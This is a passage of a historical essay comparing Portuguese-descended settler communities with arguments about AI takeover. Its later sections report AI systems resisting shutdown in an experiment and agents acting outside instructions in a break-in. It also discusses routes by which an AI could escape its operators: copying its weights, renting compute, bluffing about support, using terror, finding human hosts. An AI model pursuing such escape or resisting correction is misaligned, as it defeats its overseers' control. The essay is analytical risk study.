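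The Topasses married local women, and these marriages brought alliances. Their leader Mateus da Costa, who died in 1672, married a princess of Amanuban, in western Timor. The marriage obliged him to support her family and gave him a base against his rivals. Since few non-Christians owned muskets, a small force of Topasses could dominate much of the island, and in 1670 they also brought the east into loose submission.

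The contact that mattered most to them weakened in the eighteenth century. The Dutch defeated them heavily in 1749. Their wars with the governors frightened off the merchants of Macau, and Chinese traders replaced those merchants. The sandalwood was also running out. In *Dutch Colonialism and Portuguese Land Legacies in Flores*, Hägerdal finds that the Hornays and Da Costas seem to have disappeared from Larantuka in the 1760s, with no sign of a fight. Local Catholic rulers, long tied to them by marriage, took over. A Dutch official, Emanuel Francis, still called the people of eastern Flores "Black Portuguese" in 1832, although this can have been true of only some of them. Portugal ceded the area to the Dutch in 1859.

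On Timor the two families became petty kings of Oecusse, a small territory on the north coast, and married into the local royal house. They ruled by turns into modern times. By then most of their ancestors were Timorese or Florenese, and they held the same position as other local rulers. Yet the Timorese, in traditions written down over the past two centuries, still called the Topasses *Kase Metan*, "Black Foreigners". The lançados' neighbours on the Upper Guinea coast left almost no such record of them.

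### English names in Sierra Leone

English traders made the same kind of marriage on the coast south of Freetown, but their families took a different course. In *White Roots*, Jones describes three descent groups in southern Sierra Leone: the Caulkers of Shenge, the Tuckers of Gbap and the Rogerses of Kpaka chiefdom. They take their names from Englishmen who married African women in the late seventeenth century. The names recur in the Royal African Company's records, and each group has traditions about its English ancestor.

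According to a common account, John Tucker and Zachary Rogers arrived together in 1665 and married daughters of a chief of the Sherbro, the people of that coast, to gain the right to trade. In this account, their children could claim chieftaincies because the Sherbro traced descent through women. Matrilineal succession does not usually work quite this way. Under the succession Almada described farther north, a chief's daughter's children had no such claim. Either the Sherbro were more flexible, or the wives belonged to the ruling line in some other way, or the account simplifies a more complicated rise to power.

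These families became chiefs within African society rather than forming a trading quarter beside it. Their outside contact was a company that wanted slaves and ivory. They kept an English surname and a story, which seems to have been enough to distinguish a family but did not make them a separate people like the one Moore saw at Tancrowall.

Europeans also influenced the Sherbro. In *Discourses of the ‘Civilized Man’*, Ménard describes how prominent Sherbro families took in Europeans by marriage and adopted Christianity and literacy. Sherbro people around Freetown still point to this history when they call themselves "civilised". The Sherbro, whom families joined in the 1660s, are themselves open to being absorbed by other groups. In *Narratives of Colonial Encounters*, Ménard notes that in some districts others may see them as having merged into the larger Temne- or Mende-speaking groups,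 while near Freetown they have a reputation for readily becoming Krio.

### The cases compared

The answers to the same four questions look like this:

| Group | Outside contact | Source of spouses | Armed power | How long a separate name lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Portuguese" of the Gambia | Cape Verdean priest, English buyers | African and Luso-African families | Little | 1500s to at least 1735 |
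| "Portuguese" of Ziguinchor | Cacheu and Cape Verde; little from Portugal after about 1800 | African, Luso-African and Cape Verdean families | Small local garrison | 1645 to at least 1908 |
| Muzungos of the Zambezi | Portuguese titles, priests and guns; immigrants from India | Mixed, Indian and African families | Slave armies and stockades | 1570s to about 1920 |
| Topasses of Timor and Flores | Macau merchants, friars, deserters | Timorese and Florenese families, some royal | Muskets; dominant until 1749 | Late 1500s to at least 1832 |
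| Anglo-African families of Sierra Leone | Royal African Company | Sherbro families | Authority as chiefs | Surnames from the late 1600s until today; no separate people |

Arms helped the muzungos and the Topasses to rule, but the "Portuguese" of the Gambia lasted for generations with little force of their own. Men in all five groups took local wives, so marriage cannot explain why some names lasted longer than others. The table is least helpful on the question that matters most to the absorption view, which is what would have happened without outside contact, because all five groups had some for most of their history.

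Identities also survived in quite different forms. *Africa and the wider world* notes that in many "Portuguese" communities beyond Portugal's jurisdiction, the Portuguese element amounted to names, nominal Catholicism and the wearing of hats. Such people claimed the connection when it suited them. Whether this counts as survival depends on the criterion. Most of the groups in the table kept a distinct name that neighbours recognised for at least two centuries, but within a generation or two they may have stopped living in a way that a visitor from Lisbon would have recognised as his own.

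### The settlements that left no record

These cases came to historians' attention because they lasted. Priests, clerks and rival traders had more than seven times as long to write about a group that lasted three hundred years as about one that merged with its neighbours in forty.

The effect can be large. Suppose a hundred bands of foreign traders settled among stronger hosts. Twenty kept a separate name for two centuries, and their neighbours soon absorbed the other eighty. If records survived for eight in ten of the lasting groups and one in ten of the absorbed ones, historians would know of sixteen lasting groups and eight absorbed ones. They would conclude that two-thirds lasted, when the true share was one-fifth.

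The odds of survival among known cases equal the true odds multiplied by *r*, which is how many times more likely a lasting group is to leave a record than one that died out. In the example, *r* is 8. The same two-to-one majority among known cases would imply a true survival rate of 50 per cent if *r* were 2, and about 9 per cent if *r* were 20. Nobody can measure *r*, because that would mean counting the groups that left no trace.

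The choice of comparisons adds to the bias. The muzungos and Topasses attract historians because it is surprising that they were still "Portuguese" after so long. Nobody has a list of every crew that deserted or was shipwrecked between 1450 and 1700, and comparisons drawn from one would look quite different. There is also no agreed unit to count. Some families at Ziguinchor kept the name until the twentieth century while others presumably joined Diola villages in every generation, so the town would count as a survival and many of its families as absorptions.

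The known cases show that a small group with weak support from home could keep a separate name for centuries, but not how rare that was. If the grandchildren of the Portuguese in Bento Correa da Silva's village, south of Cape Verga, had become indistinguishable from their neighbours by 1660, no one would have had any reason to write it down. It would therefore be wrong to say that most such groups kept their identity, or that most lost it.

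## Conquerors with and without a home society in arguments about AI takeover

The commander Afonso de Albuquerque sailed from Portugal for the Indian Ocean in 1506, eight years before Manuel I forbade his subjects to become lançados. Manuel wanted the ports that controlled the ocean's trade, and by 1515 Afonso had taken Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for him. Writers on artificial intelligence have cited Afonso's career as evidence that a small force can take over large regions far from home.

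Some researchers worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control of human societies. Sceptics answer that such a system would start in a single laboratory with very little money or equipment, so it would need almost unlimited powers to overcome everybody else. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research project AI Impacts, replied that three conquerors started with very little and had no such powers.

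### Three small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He made allies on the way to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. An uprising drove him out, but he returned with a much larger alliance and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He seized the emperor at a meeting and then gave orders through him.

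Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. He wanted to hold strategic ports, not to rule empires. Kokotajlo overstates Afonso's success when he writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513. That year Afonso attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and failed to take it.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place and quarrels within its own ranks. Its technology and strategy need to be only somewhat better than its opponents'. He doubts that technology alone was enough. If Cortés had trained 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment and gone home, they probably would not have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the conquerors also had more diplomatic skill, because they or their countrymen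 had done this sort of thing before.

He described the process in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. A conqueror gets people to obey him partly by beating his rivals and partly by becoming a Schelling point, the choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Each victory brings him allies for the next battle, so he never has to fight everyone at once.

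An AI takeover might therefore need no miraculous weapons. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between human factions rather than a war between humans and robots. One faction has AI advisers, and by the time it wins, the advisers are in charge. He says the history makes takeover by a small AI system less implausible than some people think, but that it proves nothing about AI.

### What home supplied

Kokotajlo writes that the three conquests were "more or less completed without support from home". He explains that Spain and Portugal did send reinforcements, but that nowhere near the whole nation fought in these wars. This shows that a small part of a country's strength was enough, but not that the conquerors could have succeeded without a country behind them.

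Kokotajlo qualifies his own argument in two ways. Afonso had more reinforcements and support than Cortés and Pizarro, and those two may have got their first audiences with rulers only because they claimed to represent a large state. He later said that the second point also applied to Afonso, and that the claim was sometimes a lie. When Cortés spoke of the forces behind him, the governor of Cuba was sending men to arrest him. Kokotajlo thought an AI system might bluff similarly, by telling people that every later AI would give them the same advice, so they might as well come to terms with this one.

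An obvious objection, which nobody seems to have published at any length, is that these conquerors had a home society behind them and an AI system would not. Spain and Portugal had built the ships, bred the horses, forged the steel and trained the soldiers before anyone sailed. The existence of these countries also made threats of reinforcement believable, and they later sent the settlers and officials who held what the first men had taken. An AI system that broke with the people who run it would be defying the only society able to supply it. On this view, the conquerors are precedents for the advance party of a large society, and their history is weak evidence about a small force with no society behind it.

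Kokotajlo's own summary of Peru supports the objection. The Spanish had made Manco Inca a puppet ruler. When he rebelled, his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. Pizarro could not have lost four columns out of 168 men, so many more Spaniards must have arrived by sea. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro landed.

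### The same king's outlaws

The lançados came from the same kingdom in the same decades, but the king was trying to stop them. Manuel I appointed Afonso's successors in the east while he was stripping Christians on the Guinea mainland of their property. Afonso arrived with a royal fleet and took ports by assault, whereas a lançado arrived with whatever he could carry and lived in a noble's house for as long as the noble allowed it.

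The lançados had the skill that Kokotajlo credits to the conquerors. But even João Ferreira, who married the Grand Fula's daughter, gained ivory but no territory through his diplomacy.

Almada and Bartolomeu André, who both knew the coast and its traders well, wanted Portugal to take land there. Both appealed to the king, and neither proposed that the traders do it alone. This is some of the best evidence for the objection, because it shows what informed people of the time thought a conquest required. It is not conclusive, since André also wanted an office that only the king could give him.

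### What else differed

Afonso and the lançados differed in their aims as well as in royal support. Afonso had come to seize ports, whereas the lançados had come to trade, so they were not failed conquerors. They may not have aimed at conquest because they lacked the power for it, since a man living alone among several thousand strangers has little reason to plan one. But a merchant with a good host and a steady supply of hides might not have wanted conquest even if he had commanded soldiers.

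Afonso's thousand men also obeyed one commander, while the early lançados lived scattered among separate hosts. A thousand armed deserters who had stayed together on the Gambia might have become a serious power without any help from Lisbon. Because the lançados on this coast lacked both a king's backing and an army, nobody can separate the effects of the two.

Disease affected the newcomers differently in each region. In Mexico, smallpox killed many people on all sides. Readers told Kokotajlo that he had underrated it, and for a while he added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but he withdrew the caveat after reading more history. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors* he listed forecasts before reading a long nineteenth-century history of both conquests, then marked them. He had been 80 per cent confident that, after reading it, he would give Cortés more than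 a one-in-ten chance of winning without smallpox. He still put the chance above one in ten afterwards, because Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor for months before the disease arrived.

No epidemic helped Afonso, which is Kokotajlo's best reason for thinking that disease was not essential. On the Upper Guinea coast, disease hindered the Portuguese. A king who sent an army there would probably have lost much of it to the fevers that killed newcomers at Cacheu, so royal support would have helped less than it did in Goa.

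The states of Upper Guinea were also harder to take over. Their trade ran through many small kingdoms on several rivers and had no single centre. Afonso, by contrast, attacked rich port cities that depended on sea trade and stood within range of his ships' guns, and Cortés could rule in Mexico for a time by holding one man captive in a palace. A commenter on Kokotajlo's forecasts made a similar point about the Maya, arguing that the Spanish did much less well against them because they were already divided into many small powers.

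African rulers on this coast had also been dealing with Europeans for half a century when the first lançados were outlawed. The Inca, according to the history that Kokotajlo read, knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, while Pizarro had visited Cortés before sailing. If Kokotajlo is right that the conquerors' advantage came from experience, the lançados should have had little advantage over hosts who already knew Europeans.

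### Cortés as an outlaw

The easiest reply to the objection is that Cortés's expedition was also illegal, and he conquered an empire while his own superiors were trying to stop him. A Spanish force twice as large as his own landed to arrest him. He left 200 men guarding the emperor, marched to the coast with the rest, surprised the newcomers and defeated them.

But Cortés then took the survivors into his army, so his superiors had accidentally reinforced him. Since the arresting force had been twice the size of his, these recruits probably outnumbered the men he had brought. A hostile home society could still be very useful. The lançados, too, kept getting goods from Santiago while they were outlaws. Cortés could also hope to win forgiveness by conquering an empire, and in 1522 the Spanish king made him its governor. The lançados had nothing comparable to offer Manuel I, because he lost money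 on every hide they sold to a foreigner.

An AI system could not expect a second group of AI systems from its homeland to land on its side by mistake, though its operators might want to keep using it after it had disobeyed them, as the Portuguese crown wanted to keep Bibiana Vaz's trade. Other AI systems already at work in the world might join it. If they had the same training and were willing to cooperate, they would be more like Cortés's captured Spaniards than his Mexican allies. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well, but whether they would depends on how people build them, and sixteenth-century history provides no evidence about that.

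### Local allies

Kokotajlo can also point out that most of the conquerors' soldiers did not come from home. By his figures, Cortés made his final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards were roughly 1 per cent of the army. He later put the local share at 98 per cent. Afonso used local troops in many of his battles and to garrison the ports he took. An AI system might likewise find nearly all the help it needed among people.

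This is the better reply, because it shows how few people a conqueror needed from his own society. But the lançados also had local helpers, from their grumetes to their wives' relatives. The difference is that Cortés led his alliance, or at least ended up in control of it, while a lançado was a junior member of his host's.

Local powers had their own reasons for these alliances. A commenter on the talk noted that Mexico's peoples were often hostile to one another and looked for allies against the strongest of them, so they were using Cortés as much as he was using them. On a smaller scale, the lord of Casão also used a foreigner for his own purposes when he sent Ferreira to the Grand Fula. The foreigners came to dominate only in Mexico.

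Spain's support probably mattered most after the victory. In 1521 Cortés's allies could have overwhelmed a thousand Spaniards if they had turned on them together. According to Kokotajlo, the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the region. They could do that as more Spaniards arrived. However, the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, kept a favoured status, and the Spanish ruled through local elites for many years. Still, a leader with no prospect of reinforcements would have had to keep treating his allies as well as a lançado treated his host.

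*Cortés AI Risk and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that Cortés, being weak, relied heavily on terror to frighten enemies and win over waverers, and that an AI system that needed human help and was unsure of winning might use torture in the same way. The lançados were far weaker than Cortés and gave presents instead. Terror works only for someone whom the victims cannot easily kill, and a trader sleeping in a noble's house was easy to kill. A weak AI system might therefore try to please the people it depended on, as the lançados did, rather than terrorize them, at least until it could protect itself.

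### The expeditions left out

Kokotajlo's list contains only successes. He denies picking his cases to suit the argument, pointing out that three men from one small region conquered three separate areas within a few decades. He adds that he had not heard of Afonso until the morning he began the essay. He had thought of Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a third such conqueror, searched, and found Afonso.

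That is a fair test of whether Cortés and Pizarro were unique, but it leaves out small groups that settled abroad without conquering anyone. A search for small groups of Portuguese who settled on a foreign coast around 1510 would have found the lançados. The history of settler groups has the same selection problem, because groups that vanished left few records.

In the essay he wrote that the conquistadors had not made many failed attempts. When asked about failures in the June talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and he said this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. On that estimate, two of eight to fourteen expeditions in the Americas succeeded, a rate of 14 to 25 per cent.

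Kokotajlo reasonably answers that most of these parties never met an empire, and that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell. Even a 14 per cent success rate would be alarming if it applied to AI systems trying to take over the world. But the rate covers only groups that attempted conquest. Groups tend to make the attempt when they think they can win, and the lançados, who never tried, would not appear even in a complete list of failures. The rate therefore overstates what a typical small group could have done. An AI system might also wait until its chances were good, so this correction is less reassuring when applied to AI.

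The participants also disagreed about what counts as success. The commenter who mentioned the Maya argued that the Portuguese became one minor power among many in India, achieved little in China or Japan and held only a few insecure ports in East Africa. As late as 1800, he wrote, Europeans in Africa were "mostly supplicants to local powers", which describes the lançados' position well. Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when the local people lost any realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if full control took another century. By that standard, Mexico fell early. On the Upper Guinea coast, Africans kept that chance for about four centuries, until the colonial armies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

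### What one matched pair can show

Comparing Afonso with the lançados controls for the kingdom, the period and much of the equipment, but not for aims, numbers, disease or the kind of state they met. If royal support made the difference, we would expect Afonso to take ports and the lançados to live as guests. We would expect the same if local states and fevers made the difference, so the outcome gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

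Cases in which support and local conditions came in other combinations are more useful:

| Case | Support from Portugal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Afonso in the Indian Ocean, 1506–1515 | Royal fleets, about a thousand soldiers | Took and held several major ports |
| Lançados, early 1500s | None from the crown; trade with Santiago | Lived under African hosts |
| Cacheu after 1615 | Royal captain and small garrison | Held a town, but the Pepel controlled its water |
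| Angola after 1575 | Royal backing for conquest | Took extensive territory |
| Topasses on Timor, about 1670 | No governor; merchants from Macau and friars | Dominated much of the island |

Angola is evidence that African states were not simply too strong for a royal force. At Cacheu, on the lançados' own coast, a captain and a small garrison could achieve little. A much larger force might have done better, but the crown never sent one, so the most useful comparison is missing.

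The Topasses are the hardest case for the objection. A few hundred men with muskets dominated much of an island without a royal fleet or governor. They would have been a better example for Kokotajlo than Cortés, whose superiors were nearby. But the Topasses took many decades to gain this power, and they married into ruling families along the way. They lost their dominance in the eighteenth century, when the Dutch defeated them and the Macau merchants who bought their sandalwood stopped coming.

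## Whether an AI system seeking independence would have to merge as they did

An AI system that left its operators' control might be too weak to conquer anyone and might have to live among people for a long time. The lançados were in that position, and within a few generations their descendants were mostly African by ancestry. They needed supplies, a protector, a trade that made them worth protecting, and African women to have children with. Each need drew them closer to their hosts. Writers on AI do not appear to have discussed the lançados or tested whether the same needs would draw an AI system closer to the people it lived among.

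An AI system could leave in two ways, both described in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It could copy its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, to computers outside its developer's data centre, or it could persuade people to let it own property, sign contracts and bring legal claims. The first way resembles that of the lançados of 1518, who were runaways, and the second that of the settlers at Cacheu in 1588, who had the king's permission to be there.

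### Electricity, chips and repairs

The lançados could live on local millet and needed ships mainly for the imports that made them useful. An AI system needs electricity and working computers, which people currently supply.

Jeffrey Heninger argued on the AI Impacts blog that an AI that killed every human today would probably doom itself. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. Heninger wrote that power stations need operators and spare parts, and that the graphics processors that run AI models last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Only a few firms work at each step, and their engineers learn much of the job from one another because nobody has written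 it down.

An AI system that could not replace its processors would run only until they failed. If their ages were spread evenly from new to six years and each failed at six, the system would lose half of them in three years and the rest by the end of the sixth. A lançado who saw no ship for six years would have run out of wine and beads, but he could still have eaten and talked.

Heninger considered the reply that a very capable system could learn to do all this work itself. He thought it would have to practise first, and that people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own power grid more easily than they would notice its deception. It could also coerce or persuade the skilled workers, but there are many of them, scattered around the world. A reader objected that Heninger had overlooked partial solutions because he had not tried to think through the problem as the AI would.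 The criticism is fair, because he gave no estimate of how long the system would have to wait. The reader still agreed that there would be some wait.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated when AI systems might be able to survive without people. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build the power stations to run them. She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

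She expects companies to build most of it themselves. Once AI can handle a step in its own production, AI developers and chipmakers will race to automate that step to save time and money. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

The technology journalist Timothy Lee disagreed with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, their 2026 debate with the editor Clara Collier in the magazine Asterisk. He put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

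Lee drew on his reporting about robots. Six years earlier he had seen sidewalk delivery robots working well and written that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but they are still not everywhere. He thinks human hands are far better than robot hands at tasks such as picking up an object without crushing it, and that human bodies can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would cost too much to keep running. He expects firms to keep using cheap specialised machines for up to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest. He estimates that building the 100 million to a billion robots he has in mind would take 10 to 20 years, even with a good prototype.

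Cotra thinks poor control software limits humanoid robots more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful, and factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. She also mentioned that very capable systems could skip robots by directing laboratory work towards tiny machines that reproduce themselves. Lee thought this route might take decades too.

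They also disagreed about unwritten knowledge. Lee guessed that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because doing so is profitable. She added that more capable systems might learn it by trial and error.

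Neither forecast rests on a measurement of the whole supply chain, and Cotra said she would like somebody to make one. Lee's delivery robots may be a poor guide to chip factories, where the profits from automation could be far larger. But his point about unwritten knowledge is stronger against a runaway system than against Cotra's forecast, which describes a population of AI systems that companies have already installed in mines, factories and power stations. A single system that escaped from a laboratory would first have to take over those installations or get the systems running them to cooperate.

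Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems going. She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled workers might eventually be enough if AI directed them through cameras and earpieces. He thought this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would take tens of millions of workers, and he hoped people would refuse. Cotra cares about the number because a few thousand people might be coerced or volunteer.

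An AI system that needs people does not necessarily need its operators. The lançados bought from the French when the Portuguese king cut them off, and an AI system with money could rent computers from anyone who would accept it as a customer. It would have many sellers of electricity and computer time to choose from, but few makers of advanced chips. It could therefore change suppliers fairly easily from month to month, but would have much less choice over five or six years. In 2026, AI agents in a test run by their developer, OpenAI, acted outside their instructions. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes hundreds of them as taking part in a break-in at another company. The agents presumably still depended on OpenAI's computers.

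### A host who can rewrite his guest

A lançado needed a host because no law protected him, and the law would not protect a runaway AI system either. The lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain why in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026). AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, so those companies decide what happens to them, and the state backs their decisions. Anyone who knowingly ran an escaped copy would probably be breaking the law, so the system would need a firm, a government or a private person willing to take that risk.

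An AI system seeking independence would be safer in one way than a lançado living in a single noble's house, because it could run in a dozen places under different hosts, and no host could destroy it alone.

But any host who held an AI system's weights could also change them. A Serer noble could harass his guest or throw him out, but an AI system's host could copy it, train the copy to be more compliant, and delete the original. The host could also decide what the system's successors would be like, whereas the lançados' children grew up partly African because of the families they were born into.

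Hosts on the Guinea coast also answered for their guests. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, describes a hypothetical AI system that nobody answers for. It earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then causes harm, a court would find no responsible person.

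They take a solution from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI system's money or "arrest" its software. On this model, personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and a community can confer some without the others. A system that a court could deal with directly would need a host less.

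Leibo and his colleagues also imagine a bond closer to kinship. A community might rely for generations on an AI system that keeps its language and history, teaches its children and advises its leaders, and might come to regard the system as an ancestor. They compare the system to the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which the law has recognised since 2017 as a legal person and an ancestor of the local Māori people. Such a system would have very strong protectors and would owe its place to one community. The community would still know the system was not one of its members, much as Timorese traditions gave the Topasses a place while calling them "Black Foreigners".

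### Staying useful

The lançados were worth protecting because they knew what ships' captains wanted and where to get it. An AI system might also act as a broker, perhaps between people and other AI systems, but it would more likely sell its own work, such as software or medical research.

An AI system's knowledge would lose value sooner than the lançados' did. A trader's knowledge of the Gambia in 1580 was still valuable in 1600, but an AI system from 2026 would soon be competing with better ones, including new models from the company it had left.

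To keep up, it would have to improve itself. In a later 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a way to measure how well machines could do this alone. She asks how much output in a field would fall if all the people left. In farming, it would fall by 100 per cent, because tractors still need people to operate them. She uses "adequacy" for the first point at which some output would continue without people. She thinks AI systems have probably not reached it even in AI research, though she is unsure and expects them to within a couple of years. She thinks progress would stop within weeks if agents replaced every human researcher today.

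If she is right, a system that left its operators now could not stay competitive on its own. It could adopt improvements from models that other developers publish, but each one would make it more like those models. A lançado also adapted to keep his trade, by learning languages and attending funerals, but he did not have to replace part of his own mind.

### Copying instead of descent

The need for local partners affected the lançados most, because each marriage to an African reduced the founder's share of his descendants' ancestry. Software does not need a partner to have successors, and the thousandth copy of a model can be identical to the first, so copying alone does not cause a similar dilution.

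The children of João Ferreira and the Grand Fula's daughter would have learned their mother's language because she raised them. A copied AI system would already have the original's languages and habits, without anyone having to raise it. It would need only a computer to run on, so a hardware supplier would take the place that African families had in the lançados' lives.

A copied system can still change in other ways. Developers retrain models, and an independent system would have reasons to retrain itself, such as competition. A model's successors can inherit whatever it has learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper to Lo and Zhao's, calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the old theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

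Suppose that each round of retraining replaces a fraction *d* of whatever made the system distinct. After *n* rounds, (1 − *d*)^*n* is left. Lo and Zhao estimate that AI models now go through between 25 and 120 cycles of training and release in one human generation. Even small changes add up over that many cycles:

| Replaced in each cycle | Left after 25 cycles | Left after 120 cycles |
|---|---|---|
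| 0.5% | 88% | 55% |
| 1% | 78% | 30% |
| 5% | 28% | 0.2% |

Marriage to outsiders left 50 per cent of the settlers' ancestry after one generation. Retraining would have the same effect if it replaced 2.7 per cent of what makes a system distinct in each of 25 cycles, or 0.6 per cent in each of 120. Nobody has measured this share, *d*, for a real system, and "distinct" is an imprecise word, since a retrained model might change its writing style completely while its goals stayed the same. Retraining is also optional, whereas a man who wanted legitimate children on the coast in 1520 had to marry an African. A system could store an unchanged copy and return to it later, though by then the copy would be out of date.

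Customers could change the system without altering any single copy. According to *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), models that score well attract more users, so developers build more new models from them. If slightly different copies of a runaway system competed for customers, the ones customers liked would earn more and could rent more computers. If one copy in a thousand were of a version that customers preferred, and that version grew 10 per cent faster per cycle than the rest, it would outnumber them after about 73 cycles, or about 18 years if a cycle takes three months.

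The result would look like absorption even though no copy had merged with anything. The "Portuguese" of the Guinea coast may have changed in a similar way if the families who gave up trade also gave up the name.

Lo and Zhao ask whether this kind of selection would favour systems that help people. In their model, a lineage is a set of copies that share a model's weights or training. A copy can use some of its resources to serve humans, or use all of them to make more copies. Because the copies share weights and infrastructure, a single failure can hit all of them, and people then restart some. If people mostly restart the helpful ones, a lineage that does some helpful work can outgrow one that does none.

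This incentive is limited. If people offer no reward except restarts, the share of helpful work that selection favours cannot exceed *p*/*c*, where *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy uses by helping. If the chance of failure is 2 per cent and helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, the ceiling is 20 per cent. By their formula, if people identify helpful copies correctly only nine times in ten, the share drops to about 8 per cent. If the lineage can also restart its own copies with a tenth of the capacity that people have, the share drops to zero.

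This is a mathematical model with no data behind it, and its results depend on its assumptions. But its logic fits the lançados, who treated their hosts well because they had nowhere else to turn when things went wrong. Lo and Zhao also point out that when everyone shares the benefits of helpful AI equally, the people who tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones gain nothing extra and may stop doing it. The lançados' arrangement did not have this weakness, because a noble who lodged a trader received the gifts himself and so had good reason to look after a useful guest.

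### Goals, allegiance or a name

For an AI system, as for the settlers, merging could mean changing its allegiance, its goals or how it describes itself. The lançados broke their allegiance to the king almost at once by staying on the coast, though some of their successors took it up again. Their goals stayed fairly constant for as long as there was trade. They kept their description of themselves longest, and the "Portuguese" of Ziguinchor still called themselves that in the twentieth century.

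It is unclear even what an AI system's name refers to. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper about how people recognise an AI's character, reports a scheme with six possible answers. The self could be the weights, a single running instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, or a model together with the software around it.

Hao and Ho (2026), of Emory University, tested what happens when training supplies an answer. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, they took five openly available models and trained versions of each to say that "I" meant one of five things. For each answer they used 1,200 short exchanges, which contained no statements about wishes, values or consciousness. They then told each version that a maintainer proposed to end one part of its deployment, such as its weights or its current goal, and asked whether it approved. They also told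 it that an identical deployment existed elsewhere and asked whether that deployment was itself.

| "I" means | Rise in refusals to end that thing (percentage points) | Says an identical deployment is itself |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 45 | 70% |
| This running instance | 52 | 0% |
| The model family | 27 | 39% |
| The goal | 8 | 80% |
| The preferences | 24 | 83% |

Before this training, the models identified an identical deployment as themselves less than 1 per cent of the time. Most versions became more willing to give up other parts, so the training did not simply make them more protective of everything. Versions trained to identify with their weights usually refused to let a maintainer delete them, but 74 per cent of the time they agreed to be shut down and replaced by an identical deployment.

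These are answers to short written scenarios, where agreeing to something has no consequences for the model. Even so, the experiment suggests that AI systems may not lose the parts of their identity in the same order as the settlers did. The name "Portuguese" lasted because families taught it to their children. A model's description of itself changed after 1,200 exchanges, and so did its choices. For software, self-description may be the easiest thing for a host to replace.

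A system that identified with its goal would also have a different idea of what counts as merging. Under Hao and Ho's definition, such a self ends only when nothing pursues that goal any more. By that standard, the system could rent a human company's computers, adopt the company's manners and name, and share its work with people for decades without losing its identity. Someone who judged it by outward behaviour, as Guerreiro judged the scarred tangomãos, would think it had merged completely. To assess its safety, however, an observer would need to know its goal and allegiance, and could learn little about either from its name.

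### Living under the law

Some writers want to offer AI systems a legal place in human society before any of them tries to leave. Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed case for this. They expect advanced systems to have some goals that people do not share. Under present law, a company would want to switch off or reprogram such a system, and the system would have reason to resist, so each side would do best by striking first. Peace would be better for both, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

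"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People and AI systems could then make many small bargains. A system might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power, and each side would have more to gain from the next deal than from a fight. If a war destroyed 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect only 40 per cent, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gave them more.

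The lançados and their hosts got along for decades without enforceable contracts. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in small, close-knit communities settle disputes by informal norms and reputation, and a trader who lodged with one noble and mourned with his family lived in that kind of community. Salib and Goldstein discuss Ellickson's finding but answer that an economy of AI systems would involve complicated dealings among strangers, for which people need formal law.

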